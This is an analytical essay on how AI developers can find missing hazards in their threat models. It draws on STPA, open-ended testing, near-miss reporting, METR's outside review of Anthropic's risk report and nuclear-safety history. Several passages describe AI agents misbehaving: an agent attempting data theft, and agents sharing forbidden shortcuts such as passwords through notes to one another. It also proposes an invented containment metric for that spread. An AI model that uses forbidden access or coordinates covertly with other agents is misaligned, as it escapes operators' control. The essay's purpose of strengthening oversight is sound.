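Mylius's demonstration is about an AI agent that does research inside a company. In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to steal data but delay the shutdown because they are under pressure to finish an important project, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. No component has failed, and a test of the model's capabilities would not reveal the problem.

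The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is weak. Mylius compared the results with an existing safety argument for a similar system, but that argument was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Google's pilot study, which Mylius cites, is more persuasive because it dealt with a real service. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement was made after the incidents. For a fairer test, a developer could give two teams the same system and the same number of hours, have only one use STPA, and compare the hazards they find.

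STPA also depends on what analysts put in the diagram. An analyst at OpenAI in early May would probably have drawn no connection between agents working on separate tasks, because those agents had no authorised way to communicate. Mylius's demonstration started from a threat model that already listed 18 hazards, so it shows how to find new causes of a known hazard but shows little about how to find new hazards.

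### Testing without a fixed list

Testers who explore a model freely can find behaviour that no analyst thought of. The European Commission's code requires this open-ended testing only as part of analysing a risk the company has already identified. A company could therefore explore a model's hacking skills this way without ever exploring how it treats a lonely user.

The flattering GPT-4o update is some evidence that open-ended testing can find what fixed tests miss, since only hands-on testers felt uneasy about it. But they could not say exactly what was wrong. Open-ended testing tends to produce vague warnings, so it is of little use unless someone has time to investigate them.

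It is also much better at finding a behaviour than at ruling one out. If testers watch 3,000 independent runs of a model and see nothing alarming, a dangerous behaviour could still occur in one run in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With a million customer runs a day, that would be 1,000 cases daily. Even this assumes the testers would recognise the behaviour when they saw it.

### Learning from near misses

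The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber serious incidents. If a mechanism has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm each time it occurs, there is a 74 per cent chance that it will cause none in its first 30 occurrences. A company that records only serious harm would then probably know nothing about the mechanism, while one that records near misses would have 30 cases to study.

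For example, in September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that other operators could make the same mistake, but the company sent the plants no new instructions. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

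The engineer had understood the mechanism, so the failure was in passing the warning on. Current AI rules only partly address this problem. Companies that sign the EU code must consider near misses when they identify risks. If a near miss seriously weakens a company's case that a model's risks are acceptable, the company must also update its report on the model, explain why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office, but the warning may not reach other developers. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information about these incidents once a year. That may show other developers how common incidents are, but it would be a slow way to pass on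 a warning like the one about Davis-Besse.

### Asking an outsider

A company's own staff may share the assumptions behind its threat model, which is one reason to have outsiders review it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the argument left out a mechanism.

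Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 choosing what to study and 90 writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If AI does the coding, experiments and analysis ten times as fast, they take 9 days and the whole project takes 19. Research then moves more than five times as fast, although people still choose its direction.

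This omission looks like neglect, because Anthropic's own policy, rewritten the same month, defined its threshold for AI research by how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic had also reviewed the report internally before METR did, so an internal review can leave such a gap in place. We can't tell from one case how often outsiders find these gaps.

METR also found weaknesses in the evidence. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees initially gave less reassuring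 answers. Anthropic then contacted them and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The review therefore exposed a weak argument for a conclusion that was probably right, much as happened with the collider at Brookhaven.

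METR lacked the expertise to check one assumption behind Anthropic's argument, that AI research would be automated before fields such as biology. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review. It did not do so or remove anything, but readers can't see reviews that a company has blocked, and METR says it wants to end such vetoes. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary from a research organisation, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

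### The hope of a complete list

A developer that used all these methods might hope for a complete list of mechanisms. Nuclear engineers attempted something similar in the 1970s. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Rasmussen used fault trees. To draw one, an analyst starts with a failure, such as a loss of cooling water, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, independently of each other, both will fail together once in 10,000. Rasmussen planned to add up the probabilities of a vast number of such chains of failures.

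The result was the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, which the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. It covered large and small pipe breaks, stuck valves, power failures and human error. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Congressman Morris Udall and others questioned the study, and in July 1977 the NRC set up a review group chaired by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group delivered its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* in September 1978. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the group had praised the method and had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of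 the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review before publication had been inadequate.

The nuclear industry was less worried. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier reviews by the power companies' research institute, argues that the study probably overstated the risk, and that if it understated the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four.

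The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten weeks after the NRC's statement. Suppose that American power reactors had by then run for a combined 400 years. If the risk of a core melting was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one melting in that time was 2 per cent, or about 8 per cent if the risk was four times as high. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it was a reason to take Lewis's complaint about uncertainty seriously.

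WASH-1400 covered small leaks, stuck valves and human error, all of which played a part in the Three Mile Island accident. But it dealt mostly with people failing to do something they should have done, and much less with operators misunderstanding the situation and turning down a working safety system. It gave that mechanism too little weight, and a longer list of parts would not have helped much.

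After the accident, the NRC demanded better training and clearer control rooms. Power companies founded an institute to share lessons from incidents, which might have carried the warning from Davis-Besse. Plants also changed their emergency procedures. Operators previously had to identify the type of accident before they could choose the right instructions. The new procedures told them how to respond to symptoms, such as a loss of cooling, whatever the cause. This protects a plant even against a chain of events that nobody has listed. OpenAI's new rule has the same advantage, because it says staff should pause work after a serious alert unless they can show that the alert is false.

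Regulators kept using fault trees. The NRC later updated and extended WASH-1400 in a study of five plants, and in 1989 set up a special committee to review the new study. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, still complained that plant risk studies assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than experience showed. The nuclear industry had detailed designs, decades of operating records and fairly stable technology, yet it did not reach a complete list. AI developers have none of these advantages, so they should expect to keep revising their threat models.

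### Who can force a revision?

Companies that sign the EU code must assess their frameworks at least once a year after a model's release, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. The code gives as examples serious incidents and near misses involving a company's own models "or similar models". The Hugging Face break-in could therefore oblige OpenAI's competitors to reassess their frameworks too. A company that updates its framework must record what it changed and why.

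California's rules are looser. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material change.

Neither set of rules makes it easy for an outsider to get a mechanism added. Only California's Attorney General can seek fines under the state's law. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, violations include a company's failing to follow its own framework, failing to report an incident and making false statements about risk. A company that reviews its framework every year and sincerely concludes that nothing is missing has probably not broken the law. An earlier version of the bill would have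 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law each year, but only legislators can make them.

The European Commission has more power. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission could demand information, examine models and order recalls. It could use these powers to press a company to address a risk missing from its framework, though a recall would be a drastic response to such an omission.

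Most revisions will therefore have to start inside the companies. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the people who can propose a change are its Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leaders. An engineer who noticed agents leaving notes for one another would have to persuade one of them. The legal department then decides which updates are necessary, and a board committee oversees the important ones. Lawyers may be better at noticing a new legal duty than a new way for agents to cause harm, though putting the legal department in charge makes sense for a document written to comply with the law.

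A company can also revise its framework to promise less. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had wrongly come to see the old version as a binding promise to pause development under some conditions. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

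### One revision in full

Suppose a developer wants to add harm from groups of agents to its framework. It could start with the EU code, since an appendix lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk. But the code does not specify how companies should measure these or when they should act. The following rule and its numbers are invented.

The developer begins by writing down a causal path. In this path, the developer runs 10,000 agents at once on separate tasks. An agent that is stuck finds a forbidden shortcut, such as a password to another system. It leaves a note about the shortcut where other agents can read it. Some of them use the shortcut and pass it on, and together they do more damage than staff can contain.

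The developer then needs something to measure. One candidate is the average number of other agents that each offending agent leads to use the shortcut, called r here. If r is below 1, the behaviour dies out, and the expected number of agents involved is

number that start on their own / (1 − r)

The same arithmetic applies when a fall in asset prices causes further, smaller falls. If 1 agent in 2,000 starts on its own, 5 of the 10,000 do. Let r be the average number of other agents that each one directly leads to join in. With r at 0.5, an average of 10 agents end up involved, and with r at 0.8, 25 do. If r is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading until staff stop it or no agents are left for it to spread to. To estimate r, testers could tell one agent about a harmless fake password in a sealed environment, count how many others it leads to use the password, and repeat the test many times.

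The threshold for r should depend on how many agents staff can isolate before serious harm occurs. If they can isolate 20, then 5 / (1 − r) must be at most 20, so r must be at most 0.75. If r is higher, the developer has to run fewer agents at once, cut off the places where agents can leave messages, or train them to ignore unauthorised advice, and then test again.

But testers can measure the spread only through channels they know about. The EU code requires a safety margin for such uncertainty, which should reflect, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Suppose the developer decides that unknown channels could make the true r 50% higher than the measured r. The limit on the measured r then falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Without the margin, a group with a measured r of 0.7 would pass. If unknown channels raised its true r to 1.05, the behaviour could spread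 through the whole group.

The number of tests matters as well. If 40 tests produce 16 followers, the estimate of r is 0.4, which is under the limit, but the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.23 to 0.65, so the true figure for the known channels could be over it. With 200 tests and 80 followers, the estimate is the same, but the range narrows to about 0.32 to 0.50. These ranges assume that the followers act independently of one another. If a few notes attract most of the followers, the developer needs more tests.

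Somebody also has to be responsible for the risk. Under the EU code, this can be the executive in charge of research, but the executive who monitors how the company manages the risk should not also run research or products. The developer could name a chief risk officer who receives every alert involving more than one agent and can stop the work. News of the message board at OpenAI would have been more likely to reach the leaders who handled the incident if one named person had been assigned to receive it.

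### What revisions cost

The safety margin in this example could take up much of the developer's capacity. Suppose the measured r is 0.6. The developer has to plan for a true r of 0.9, at which each agent that starts on its own leads to an average of ten agents being involved. To stay within 20, it can allow only two starters, so it can run 4,000 agents instead of 10,000. If there are no unknown channels, an average of only 12.5 of the full 10,000 agents would have been involved, and the developer has given up 60 per cent of its capacity unnecessarily. It will not know whether unknown channels exist, but it can look for them and shrink the margin if a serious search finds none.

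Adding mechanisms also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, 5 tests raise at least one false alarm in about 10 per cent of releases, and 50 tests do so in about 64 per cent. Staff who see a false alarm at most releases may start to dismiss real ones. Karnofsky says some of Anthropic's old requirements were distorting its safety work, which suggests a company should be able to remove rules as well as add them. Mylius deals with the same problem by listing the ways each instruction could be unsafe, then studying in depth only those that could lead to the worst losses.

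New rules also tend to cover only incidents like the last one. Economists added finance to their models after 2008 and were then surprised by energy prices and wages. The invented rule for groups of agents has the same fault, because its causal path closely follows that of the Hugging Face break-in. A developer can check for this by applying a new rule to incidents that did not inspire it. The invented rule would not cover the teams whose programs left patients with sepsis untreated, because no forbidden behaviour spread between agents. It also would not cover the agents that flooded a shared system with requests, if each chose that tactic independently. The developer would need to test whole teams on realistic tasks to catch the first problem, and run many copies against a shared resource to catch the second.
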